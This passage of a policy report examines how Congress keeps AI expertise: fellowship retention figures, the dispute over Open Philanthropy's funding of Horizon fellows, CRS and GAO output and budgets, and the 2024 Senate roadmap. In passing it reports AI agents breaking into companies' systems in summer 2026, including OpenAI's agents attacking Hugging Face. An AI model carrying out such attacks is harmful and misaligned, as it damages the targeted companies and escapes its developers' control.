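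AAAS's *About Alumni* gives as its headline results that 76% of alumni continued to advocate for a specific policy, 88% gained lasting professional connections and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems. A chemistry professor who signs open letters and keeps in touch with old colleagues could count towards all three, so these figures don't show how many fellows stayed in policy work. With more than 4,600 alumni, AAAS could report a great deal about what happens to fellows over a whole career.

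Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy*, from the mid-2000s, reported that roughly a third of congressional science fellows had stayed in policy, a third had returned to academia and a third had gone in new directions. Comparing this with TechCongress's higher figure of two-thirds is unfair, because many scientists take the fellowship as a break from an academic career and "policy" may not include every nonprofit job that TechCongress counts.

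The AAAS programme has also run long enough for some fellows to leave Congress and later return, which a one-year follow-up would miss. Ana Unruh Cohen was a fellow in the House in 2001–02 and later worked for its Natural Resources Committee. AAAS (2025) reports that she returned in 2025 to lead the committee's Democratic staff. A count taken while she was elsewhere would have treated her departure as permanent. TechCongress placed its first fellows in 2016, so it is too early to know how many of them will return.

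Successive fellows can move a bill along if a permanent aide or an outside group remembers where the last one stopped. The American Nuclear Society sponsors two congressional fellows a year. Its 2020 fellow Bradley Williams and its 2024 fellow Emily Caffrey both worked on the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law that Congress passed in June 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (2026) describes another bill, on nuclear licensing hearings, that has been under consideration since 2008. Mike Woosley, a 2025 fellow, helped Senator Chris Coons's office reintroduce it.

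### Would they have stayed in policy anyway?

People who give up a technology salary to work in Congress are already unusually interested in public policy. TechCongress then selects applicants partly for their leadership potential in technology policy and for how the fellowship fits their career plans. Some fellows already worked in the field. Lars Schonander briefed congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation, a nonprofit, before his fellowship with the Senate Small Business Committee. A fellow like him who goes back to a think tank counts towards the two-thirds, even though the fellowship has not changed his career path.

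A better method is to compare fellows with unsuccessful finalists, as the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, did for public-sector fellowships. Fellows were more likely to work in government afterwards. The gap narrowed over time but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship. The finalists more often worked in education, consulting, law or other private business.

Selectors presumably chose the stronger or more committed finalists, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand. The study also measures work in government generally, a much looser standard than staying in Congress. Still, it is decent evidence that fellowships can change careers as well as attract people already heading for government. TechCongress could run the same comparison, since it scores every application and interviews more people than it accepts.

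Almost all the numbers so far come from TechCongress itself, which relies on them to raise money. It accepts no money from technology companies and says that no single funder provides more than a fifth of its budget. This limits bias toward particular funders, but TechCongress still has reason to present its results favorably. The same caution applies to Horizon, a newer AI-focused fellowship whose funding has been much more controversial.

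### Keeping a person or keeping a post

Retention rates show how many fellows got jobs in Congress, but not whether an office hires another technologist when one of them leaves.

TechCongress has had some success with permanent institutions, which is not counted in the 35. In 2020 it ran a one-off Congressional Digital Service Fellowship to help Congress work remotely during the pandemic, and the House later set up and funded its own digital service. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Moore also cited a fellowship that Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen had written into a defence bill. The Defense Department and Congress run it jointly, on the TechCongress model.

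In 2024 TechCongress tried to repeat this with AI in the executive branch. Its AI Safety Fellowship offered experienced technologists a year in a federal agency, helping to carry out President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The work might include assessing threats, advising on tests of AI models and drafting technical guidelines. The stipend was $190,000, and TechCongress said it would run the programme only once, to show agencies why they should hire such people themselves. TechCongress later changed "safety" to "security" in the name and most of the description.

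Fellows were to start in August or September 2024, a few months before President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Agencies that had taken on fellows to implement it then had much less reason to create permanent jobs for that work. The House's need for digital services, by contrast, did not depend on who was president.

The same congressional offices keep asking for fellows. Wyden and Schatz, who hired their fellows from the 2017 class, both have new ones in 2026, and Schatz's works on AI governance. Rounds, for whom Burke worked during the Insight Forums, has another fellow covering AI. These offices clearly value technologists, but it is less clear whether they have added a fellow to a permanent technical staff or are using a series of free fellows in place of one. House and Senate pay records could help answer that by showing whom each office hired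 when one of the 35 left and whether the replacement had any technical training.

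## The Horizon fellowship: AI specialists in government and the dispute over who pays them

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs a fellowship much like TechCongress's, but it focuses on AI and biotechnology and also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes his aim as building a pipeline of public servants who understand technology.

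Horizon's initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has worked for years to get Washington to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Critics object to its funding of Horizon because Horizon fellows now advise people who write AI law.

### Training, pay and length of stay

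Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's latest call for applicants. Candidates answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. Successful candidates will train remotely and part-time from January to March 2027, learning how the federal government works and practising writing memos. The training lasts about ten weeks, according to a Horizon Fellowship notice at Rutgers University. In April and May, the fellows will approach the hosts they want, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most will start work in the summer.

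Fellows and senior fellows serve 12 months and may get a second term. A fellow who starts in summer 2027 and renews could follow a bill through the last 18 months of the 120th Congress and help reintroduce it in the next one. TechCongress's term is too short to allow this.

Horizon pays fellows $130,000 a year. Senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, get $190,000 or more. Each also gets $17,000 towards benefits. The $130,000 salary is nearly twice the median for House staff, so an office that wants to keep a Horizon fellow must usually persuade them to take a large pay cut.

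Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000 and serve for six months. They can now go only to think tanks, though Horizon has been more flexible in the past. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles Charlie Mlcek, who joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee as an AI policy fellow straight after graduating in economics in 2025.

Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) lists one-year posts on AI security, national security and cybersecurity, with an application deadline of 22 July.

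### From 100% to "a large majority"

Horizon and its supporters have described what happens to former fellows in four different ways.

| Date | Size of the programme | Share of former fellows | What they had gone on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before 2025 | More than 50 placed | 100% | Policy and public service roles |
| Mid-2025 | More than 85 fellows and alumni | 100% | Policy and public service jobs, or graduate study |
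| Early 2026 | More than 80 placed | "A large majority" | Policy and public service |
| July 2026 | More than 100 fellows and alumni | Over 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government |

The oldest claim is from Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors that describes Antony Blinken as the current secretary of state. The next two are from Horizon's advertisements, *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The second advertisement also announced 35 more fellows for 2026, a big increase for a programme that had placed just over 80 people in about four years.

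The fall from 100% is no sign of trouble, because few alumni of a new programme have had time to leave policy work. Founders Pledge itself thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. A bigger problem is how broadly the percentages define staying in policy. A fellow who spends a year at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, and then takes a permanent job there counts as having stayed in policy without ever working in government. The mid-2025 version also counts fellows who go back to university. The latest wording counts people who "transitioned" to a policy job, which could include some who have since left it.

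These figures should therefore be compared with TechCongress's broadest measure, under which nearly all its fellows stay in policy work, rather than with the 27% of its fellows whom Congress has hired. Horizon publishes no equivalent of the 27% figure.

Congressional placements are a fairly small part of Horizon's work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five Horizon fellows had worked in Congress.

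### Who pays

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had a legal entity. He also said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing or placing fellows.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from individual donors. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but this can't be confirmed from the filings, which omit the names of the people behind nearly half the money.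 TechCongress says it depends much less on any single funder.

### The case against the arrangement

The dispute became public in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Horizon fellows were then working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

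The criticism applies even if nobody gave these fellows orders. Few offices had their own technologist, so a fellow could decide which risks sounded serious and which experts the member should hear from. Many of those experts had the same funder, Open Philanthropy. It gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given CSET $97 million, starting before the center's launch in 2019. Researchers from both testified to Congress about long-term risks. A senator who heard the same warning from an aide, a think tank and a witness could reasonably mistake it for three independent opinions.

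Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people in Washington felt they would get "one shot" at AI before Congress stopped paying attention. His point fits Kingdon's idea of policy windows well. If donors influence what Congress does while it is paying attention, they may keep bias, privacy and copyright off its agenda for years.

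Selection is another concern. Both organisations deny screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, people who worry about AI disasters are probably more likely to apply.

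Politico also raised a financial conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in its rival Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Critics feared that licensing would protect these companies from smaller competitors. This part of the case is weaker, because the donors' beliefs explain the grants well enough without a profit motive. Moskovitz also promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most, though many experts disputed that.

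Some coverage went further than the evidence. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was exercising influence "covertly", although Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. However, outsiders could not easily see how much of each salary came from Open Philanthropy, and neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would say.

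Two of the academic critics Politico quoted called the long-term risks speculative, and Venkatasubramanian compared them to science fiction. In summer 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Those incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they make it much harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculative. They don't weaken the conflict-of-interest argument, because a donor can be right about a risk and still have too much say over who advises Congress on it.

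### New critics on the right

The critics in 2023 were mostly academics worried about civil rights and present-day harms. By late 2025 the Examiner, a conservative newspaper, was making a similar complaint about export controls on advanced chips. It stressed Horizon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members fear AI catastrophe.

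In September 2026 the same newspaper ran Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, about the funding of organisations that warn of AI harms. A week later, Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Neither article appears to be specifically about Horizon, but Horizon relies on the donors and reputation that the administration has started to attack.

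### What the defenders say

Horizon's main reply is that fellows choose which hosts to approach and the host office directs their work. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account. This supervision is a good answer to the fear that a donor could dictate a bill. It is less convincing on technical advice, because offices take fellows to supply knowledge their senior aides lack. A legislative director who knows that a clause will annoy a committee chair may still not notice that a fellow has left out half of the expert debate.

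Defenders also point to Horizon's placements in nine Republican and six Democratic offices. These are good evidence that it is not partisan, but critics mostly accuse it of promoting concern about AI catastrophe, which it could do in both parties at once.

Fellows do not all think alike. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source was anonymous and based these claims on socialising with fellows, but the essays are public.

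The best reply to criticism of Horizon's funding is that a congressional office without a fellow will still hear from AI companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from June 2026, describes company-sponsored briefings filling in where Congress lacks expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said aides came to him knowing only that their boss wanted "to do something on AI". Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. The total is well over the $30.1 million in grants that Horizon received in three years, though those companies lobby on much besides AI.

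This shows that a privately funded fellow can be better than nothing, but not that private funding is better than public funding. Zwetsloot does not claim that it is, and he told Politico that government offices should ideally have permanent specialists and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary.

Zwetsloot and Levine noted that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows. The comparison is fair in that outside organisations pay the fellows in each case, but the programmes are not entirely separate. Impala's profile *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists Horizon as giving $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the Association.

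### Documented and inferred influence on bills

There is solid evidence that Horizon fellows work on AI policy. Photographs show the fellows from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices at the Senate's closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee confirmed that the committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that covers AI research. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes work "supporting export controls".

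None of this shows that a fellow wrote or changed a particular provision. The most prominent claim about a specific bill concerns the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025, and senators later folded it into their version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the text and got no answer, so the link is an inference from timing. Many national security conservatives want tighter controls on chip exports for their own reasons, and Banks could well have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

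Blumenthal's office also would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Offices have an obvious reason to play down a fellow's role once it becomes controversial, so these responses are weak evidence of what the fellows did.

The clearest documented attempt to influence legislation in Politico's account came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, rather than a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was unfinished. Open Philanthropy gave RAND a large AI grant the same month, but RAND denied that funders influence its conclusions. A researcher who shares a detailed proposal with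 40 aides may influence a bill more than a new fellow in one office.

### The rules on outside-paid staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not seem to cover fellows in Congress, although Politico and the Examiner both write that it lets nonprofits pay fellows there as well as in federal agencies. The act provides for temporary exchanges of staff between federal agencies and outside bodies, including state governments, universities and certain nonprofits. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch and names several institutions that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but it does not name the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices.

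Each chamber has its own conditions for fellows. Under Rule 41 of the Senate's standing rules, anyone from outside government who works full-time for an office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Supervisors must report outside pay to the Senate's ethics committee. Under House ethics guidance, a fellowship is mainly a form of education for the fellow, and offices should not assign work that benefits the sponsor.

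Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit that trains aides in oversight, wants a stricter standard. He told Politico that fellows should not draft bills or brief members on subjects where their backers stand to gain. This standard is easy to apply to a chip company that pays a fellow to work on chip subsidies, but much harder to apply to a donor who wants Congress to prevent a disaster and will make no money from the bill. Read broadly, it would stop a medical charity's fellow from working on health.

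David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would be easier to apply and would let a member of Congress notice when an aide and a witness have the same funder.

### Outside pay and changes of party control

Outside pay protects a fellowship from the ordinary effects of an election, because fellows' salaries do not depend on which party controls a committee's budget. Horizon can also send its next group to whichever offices want them. It seems to have done so after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, since by that November it had more fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones.

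Private funding also means that if a party turns against the donors, every fellow they pay becomes a liability to the host. A congressional salary does not carry this risk. Executive branch posts are the most exposed, because an administration hostile to effective altruism can stop accepting fellows, including those in the Rapid Response programme. Members of Congress choose their own staff, so a Republican who values a fellow can ignore the White House, though with some political damage. It is too soon after the attacks of September 2026 to know how many hosts they will deter.

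*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow directly to his personal staff for the 120th Congress. The fellow would apparently be the only person a House member has directly recruited to work solely on AI. Nobody could say that an outside donor had picked Moran's adviser, but the job will last only as long as Moran keeps his seat and wants to fund it.

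On balance, outside pay makes a supply of AI specialists more likely to survive a normal change of party control but less likely to withstand a campaign against its funders. It does little to help any one office retain knowledge. People in Horizon's network may remember why a bill failed in 2024, but the office that drafted it will lose that knowledge unless it hires the fellow or keeps good files.

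## The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office as permanent sources on AI

Aides and fellows take most of what they know with them when they leave an office. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have permanent, nonpartisan staff who serve all of Congress, so their knowledge does not depend on one member's re-election or one donor's reputation. Their work still relies on requests from members and annual funding from Congress.

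### How CRS answers a question

CRS is part of the Library of Congress and works only for members, committees and their staff. Aides can call an analyst with a question about AI and often get an answer the same day. They can also request a briefing or a written memo, which may take days or weeks. CRS keeps requests and memos confidential, so an office can test an idea for a bill without rivals or lobbyists finding out.

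CRS analysts write reports for all of Congress on subjects that many offices are likely to ask about, and supervisors check the drafts for accuracy and balance. Some reports are two-page summaries and others are long studies that take months. When the law or the technology changes, the analyst can revise a report and reissue it under the same number. Since 2018 the law has required CRS to make its reports public, but not its memos.

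A new aide can therefore find an old report easily, but not an old memo. If an office asked CRS in 2023 for a memo on licensing AI developers, the aide who filed it has probably left, and the successor may not know it exists. The office's best chance of recovering it is that the analyst who wrote it still works at CRS and someone thinks to call.

Aides of both parties trust this kind of work. In 2023, Kornberg and Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cited research showing that even the most ideological congressional aides trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. Kevin Kosar, who worked at CRS before joining a conservative think tank, told Kornberg and Kinsella that CRS analysts "have no skin in the game", an assurance that a fellow with a controversial funder cannot offer a member.

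CRS had 609 employees in 2015, more than 27% fewer than in 1994, according to the Brennan Center. It also stopped lending its experts to committees, where they could work alongside the people writing a bill.

### How GAO produces a technology assessment

GAO's auditors check how federal agencies use AI, its specialists give members of Congress informal advice, and its technology assessments explain a technology, its likely effects and what policymakers could do about it.

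GAO can start a job because a law orders it, Congress requests it, or the comptroller general, who heads the agency, decides to. Orice Williams Brown, the acting comptroller general, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) that work required by law or requested by Congress uses at least 95% of GAO's resources. GAO has more discretion over technology assessments than over its other work, because it often starts them itself when several committees are likely to need the same information.

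GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) sets out the steps of an assessment. Managers decide whether to accept the job and how risky it is. The team meets the members who asked for it, if there are any, and agrees on the questions. It reads earlier work, consults outside experts, and draws up a table that lists each question, the evidence needed to answer it, and the sources and limits of that evidence. Senior managers must approve the plan. The team then gathers evidence through interviews, documents, surveys or expert panels, and agrees its findings with GAO's lawyers and methodologists. Outside experts and the relevant agencies comment on a draft. Before publication, an independent analyst checks the source of every piece of information.

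This checking is slow, but it is about the best protection against turnover of any office in this field. Someone who joins GAO five years after a report comes out can trace a sentence in it back to the interview or document behind it. When Timothy Persons signed the handbook, he was both chief scientist and head of the science team. By March 2025 two other people held those posts, and GAO was still using the handbook.

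GAO's technology assessments end in "policy options" for anyone who might act, including companies and state governments, and GAO does not endorse any of them. It does make recommendations in its audits, mostly to agencies. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), its science team had made 210 recommendations in audits since 2019, and agencies had carried out 94 of them.

A full GAO assessment can take nearly two years. GAO also publishes two-page summaries called Science & Tech Spotlights, which typically take three months. It can comment on a draft bill within a day. In a policy window that lasts a few months, members can use GAO's quick advice and whatever is already on its website, but an assessment they request after an accident will probably arrive too late.

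### What the agencies published between the peaks

GAO has published more than 60 reports and other documents on AI since 2018. The main general works from both agencies, and a few of GAO's more specialised assessments, are listed below.

| Date | Agency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GAO | Opportunities and challenges of AI, based on a forum of experts |
| December 2019 | GAO | Machine learning in drug development |
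| November 2020 | GAO | AI in patient care |
| May 2021 | CRS | Overview of AI and policy questions |
| 2021 | GAO | Framework for holding users of AI accountable |
| August 2023 | CRS | Overview of AI for the 118th Congress |
| June 2024 | GAO | Generative AI and its commercial uses |
| October 2024 | GAO | How companies train and deploy generative AI |
| April 2025 | GAO | Environmental and human effects of generative AI |
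| June 2025 | CRS | Approaches to regulating AI in the US and abroad |
| July 2025 | GAO | Generative AI in federal agencies |
| 2026, under way | GAO | AI for cybersecurity |

Publication continued after the mood turned against AI safety in early 2025. Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, wrote all three CRS reports, so by June 2025 she had covered AI for at least four years. That was more than three times as long as the typical House legislative assistant had held the job. Other CRS analysts cover parts of the subject, such as military AI and copyright. A congressional office that lost its AI aide after 2023 could still call someone who had followed the whole debate.

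But reports published when attention to AI is low are weak evidence that Congress is still interested. The April 2025 assessment answered a request from 2023, when AI was widely covered in the news. Because of a delay of up to two years, GAO can still be publishing many reports in a quiet period as it works through requests from the last peak in attention. If members stop asking, the number of reports will fall only later.

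The work GAO starts in a quiet period is a better test, and here it did rather well. Brown included AI for cybersecurity in her list of assessments in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices, gives the start date as May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The assessment's questions cover how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use AI, what difficulties defenders face and which policies could help. None of them specifically covers a developer's own agents attacking another company, as OpenAI's did.

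Little of the work on this list concerns the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most. Brown names 44 assessments since 2019, finished or under way. Eight have AI in the title, and three of those are about medicine. None of the titles refers to AI systems acting outside their developers' control. An aide who wanted a nonpartisan account of that risk in summer 2026 would have found background on how the models work, but no GAO technology assessment devoted to the risk itself.

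### The assessment of generative AI's effects

Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters, both Democrats, asked GAO to examine the possible harms of generative AI and how to reduce them. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the technology's effects on the environment and on people, and the options for policymakers.

GAO relied heavily on others' estimates of environmental effects because companies generally do not report the details of their energy and water use. Most of those estimates cover the electricity used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions, and fewer cover water use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres accounted for about 4% of US electricity demand in 2022 and expected the share to reach 6% in 2026, but GAO could not determine how much of that was due to generative AI.

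GAO describes five risks to people and society. One is unsafe systems, whose output may be false or may help somebody do harm. GAO does not estimate how likely these risks are. It says that definite statements are difficult because the technology changes quickly and developers do not disclose some key technical information.

GAO had met the same obstacle in its October 2024 assessment. Developers told GAO that they had processes for keeping their training data in line with their own privacy and safety policies. Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development* quotes GAO as saying that it could not judge whether the processes worked without seeing the details. GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see those of private companies. Permanent staff and careful checking cannot make up for this lack of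 access on frontier AI, where companies hold most of the evidence.

The April 2025 assessment offers six options.

| Area | Option | A drawback that GAO gives |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Keep current policy | May not fully address the problems, given the gaps in knowledge |
| Environment | Improve data collection and reporting | Companies may not want to release information they consider proprietary |
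| Environment | Encourage more efficient models and hardware | May need better data from industry first |
| People | Keep current policy | Existing measures cover AI in general and may miss risks specific to generative AI |
| People | Encourage the use of existing risk management frameworks | Testing and outside review may be insufficient, costly and slow |
| People | Share best practices and set standards | Agreement among many parties takes time and money |

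These options are sensible, and a new aide could learn the main arguments from them in an afternoon. But most of the suggested actions are things that policymakers could "encourage". Somebody who had to write a bill would still have nearly all the work to do, including deciding which developers should report, what they should measure, who should receive the figures and what happens to a company that refuses.

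In February 2024, while GAO was working on his request, Markey and three colleagues introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to measure AI's environmental effects, and set up a voluntary reporting system. In *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), he said the assessment confirmed what he and others had known, and urged colleagues to pass his bill. The 2024 version had died with the 118th Congress, less than four months before GAO published the assessment.

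Because of the delay, Markey did not get the report until the next Congress. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, but GAO still finished the work for two senators who were now in the minority. A committee's majority staff could not have counted on finishing such a project after losing control of the agenda.

GAO also has turnover. Its web page for the assessment lists two contacts, one of whom, Brian Bothwell of the science team, is now described as a former director. The other, Kevin Walsh, is from GAO's information technology and cybersecurity team. Because two teams worked on the assessment, GAO still has a senior person who knows the work after Bothwell's departure.

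### The science team

GAO began publishing technology assessments in 2002, after Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team had 49 staff in 2019, 98 a year later and 166 at the end of September 2024. GAO planned to reach 175 in 2025 if Congress provided the money. Press reports often say the team has "more than 100" staff, which is correct but well out of date.

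The budget table that Brown gave the Senate does not list the team separately. GAO's staff costs averaged about $215,000 per employee in 2025, so at that average a team of 166 to 175 people would cost roughly $36 million to $38 million a year.

Most of these people do not work mainly on AI. They also cover subjects such as nuclear waste, vaccines, satellites and farming, and in 2024 they contributed to 212 reports across GAO. The Innovation Lab, whose 15 staff include eight data scientists, probably has the most hands-on AI experience. It builds AI tools for GAO's own auditors and demonstrates them to congressional offices. Kosar told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office.

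### How much Congress uses the work

GAO says it gave technical advice on AI at least 67 times in 2023 and 2024. In those years it also commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and five members. GAO presents this as evidence of growing demand for help with AI bills, but the topics it gives as examples include infectious disease, so some of the bills may have had little to do with AI.

In the most substantial case, GAO's experts advised a committee's staff over six months on several important AI bills before the committee met to amend them, sometimes replying within 24 hours. This is close to what a good technology fellow does, but the experts stay at GAO afterwards and can help the next committee. The committee's own aides still handle the partisan work, such as deciding what to concede and finding a co-sponsor.

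GAO also refers congressional staff to outside experts. In 2024, aides on a House committee asked its chief scientist and chief data scientist to suggest outside witnesses for a discussion of AI. Getting suggestions from GAO partly addresses the worry about aides and witnesses who share a funder. GAO's experts also met staff of the House AI task force in June 2024 to discuss AI in health care.

Training reaches more people but probably has less lasting effect. More than 500 congressional aides registered for four AI seminars in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and given normal turnover, most will have changed jobs since. The science team tries to offset this by contacting every new member's office at the start of each Congress. Its science events in a House office building began in April 2024 and by March 2025 had drawn people from 50 members' offices, fewer than one in ten of the total.

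GAO testified 46 times across all subjects in the 2025 fiscal year, and members or witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings, according to Brown. Old reports are useful for testimony. For a hearing on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO drew its testimony from an already published report and its existing guidance.

There is little evidence that any of this changed AI law. Brown says the 2026 spending bills alone contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's findings, but the enacted provisions she describes concern subjects such as Medicaid, air traffic control and payments to dead people, and none is about AI. However, Congress has passed few AI laws that GAO could have influenced. CRS's influence is even harder to trace because much of its advice is confidential.

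### Budgets and leadership since 2025

GAO asked Congress for $933 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 15% more than it had, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff Adds, Fraud, Cyber Work*. House appropriators proposed a deep cut instead. Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, said the cut would force him to shed at least 2,200 people at once, or 63% of the workforce, and undo the build-up in science and technology, MeriTalk reported. The final law kept funding flat at $811.9 million.

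GAO still lost almost 200 employees by spring 2026, many through early retirement or buyouts, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. Brown told a House subcommittee that GAO might take longer to start new work as a result. This could lengthen the delay for AI work, which is already nearly as long as a Congress.

Brown requested an extra $48 million, or 5.9%, from Congress for 2027, but GAO expects to lose $41 million from other sources, such as fees and one-off money for disaster and pandemic audits. Its total funding would therefore rise by less than 1%, which is less than the rise in its costs. Even if Congress granted the whole request, GAO would have 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. If the science team shrank at the same rate, it would fall from 166 people to about 150. The team may shrink less, because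 GAO lists science and technology among its priorities.

The top posts have also become less secure. Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and GAO still had an acting head the following April. The president nominates the comptroller general after a congressional commission suggests names, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The long term normally protects the agency through several changes of government, but whoever is president when it ends gets considerable influence over the agency for the next 15 years.

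President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. His administration named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian, but the Library's staff kept working under Robert Newlen, Hayden's deputy and a former interim director of CRS. The dispute matters for AI advice because the librarian appoints the director of CRS. An acting librarian from the Justice Department might also have been able to learn what members asked CRS in confidence. An aide who suspected that would be less willing to call an analyst about a bill the White House opposed, even if CRS lost no analysts.

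## The 2024 House task force and Senate roadmap, and the bills of 2026

The support agencies can keep facts about AI between peaks of attention, but members have to decide what Congress should do with those facts. Late in the first peak, two groups of members published their conclusions, four senators in a May 2024 roadmap and a House task force in a much longer report that December. The House report appeared less than three weeks before the 118th Congress ended, so only a later Congress could act on it.

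### The Senate roadmap

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, wrote the roadmap with Republican Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes how the group first arranged off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. The group then held nine AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023 and drew on them for the 31-page roadmap.

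The roadmap has eight sections, each with several recommendations (Stimers, Wooten and colleagues, 2024, *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) put the total at more than 80. The most expensive recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, a figure that came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*.

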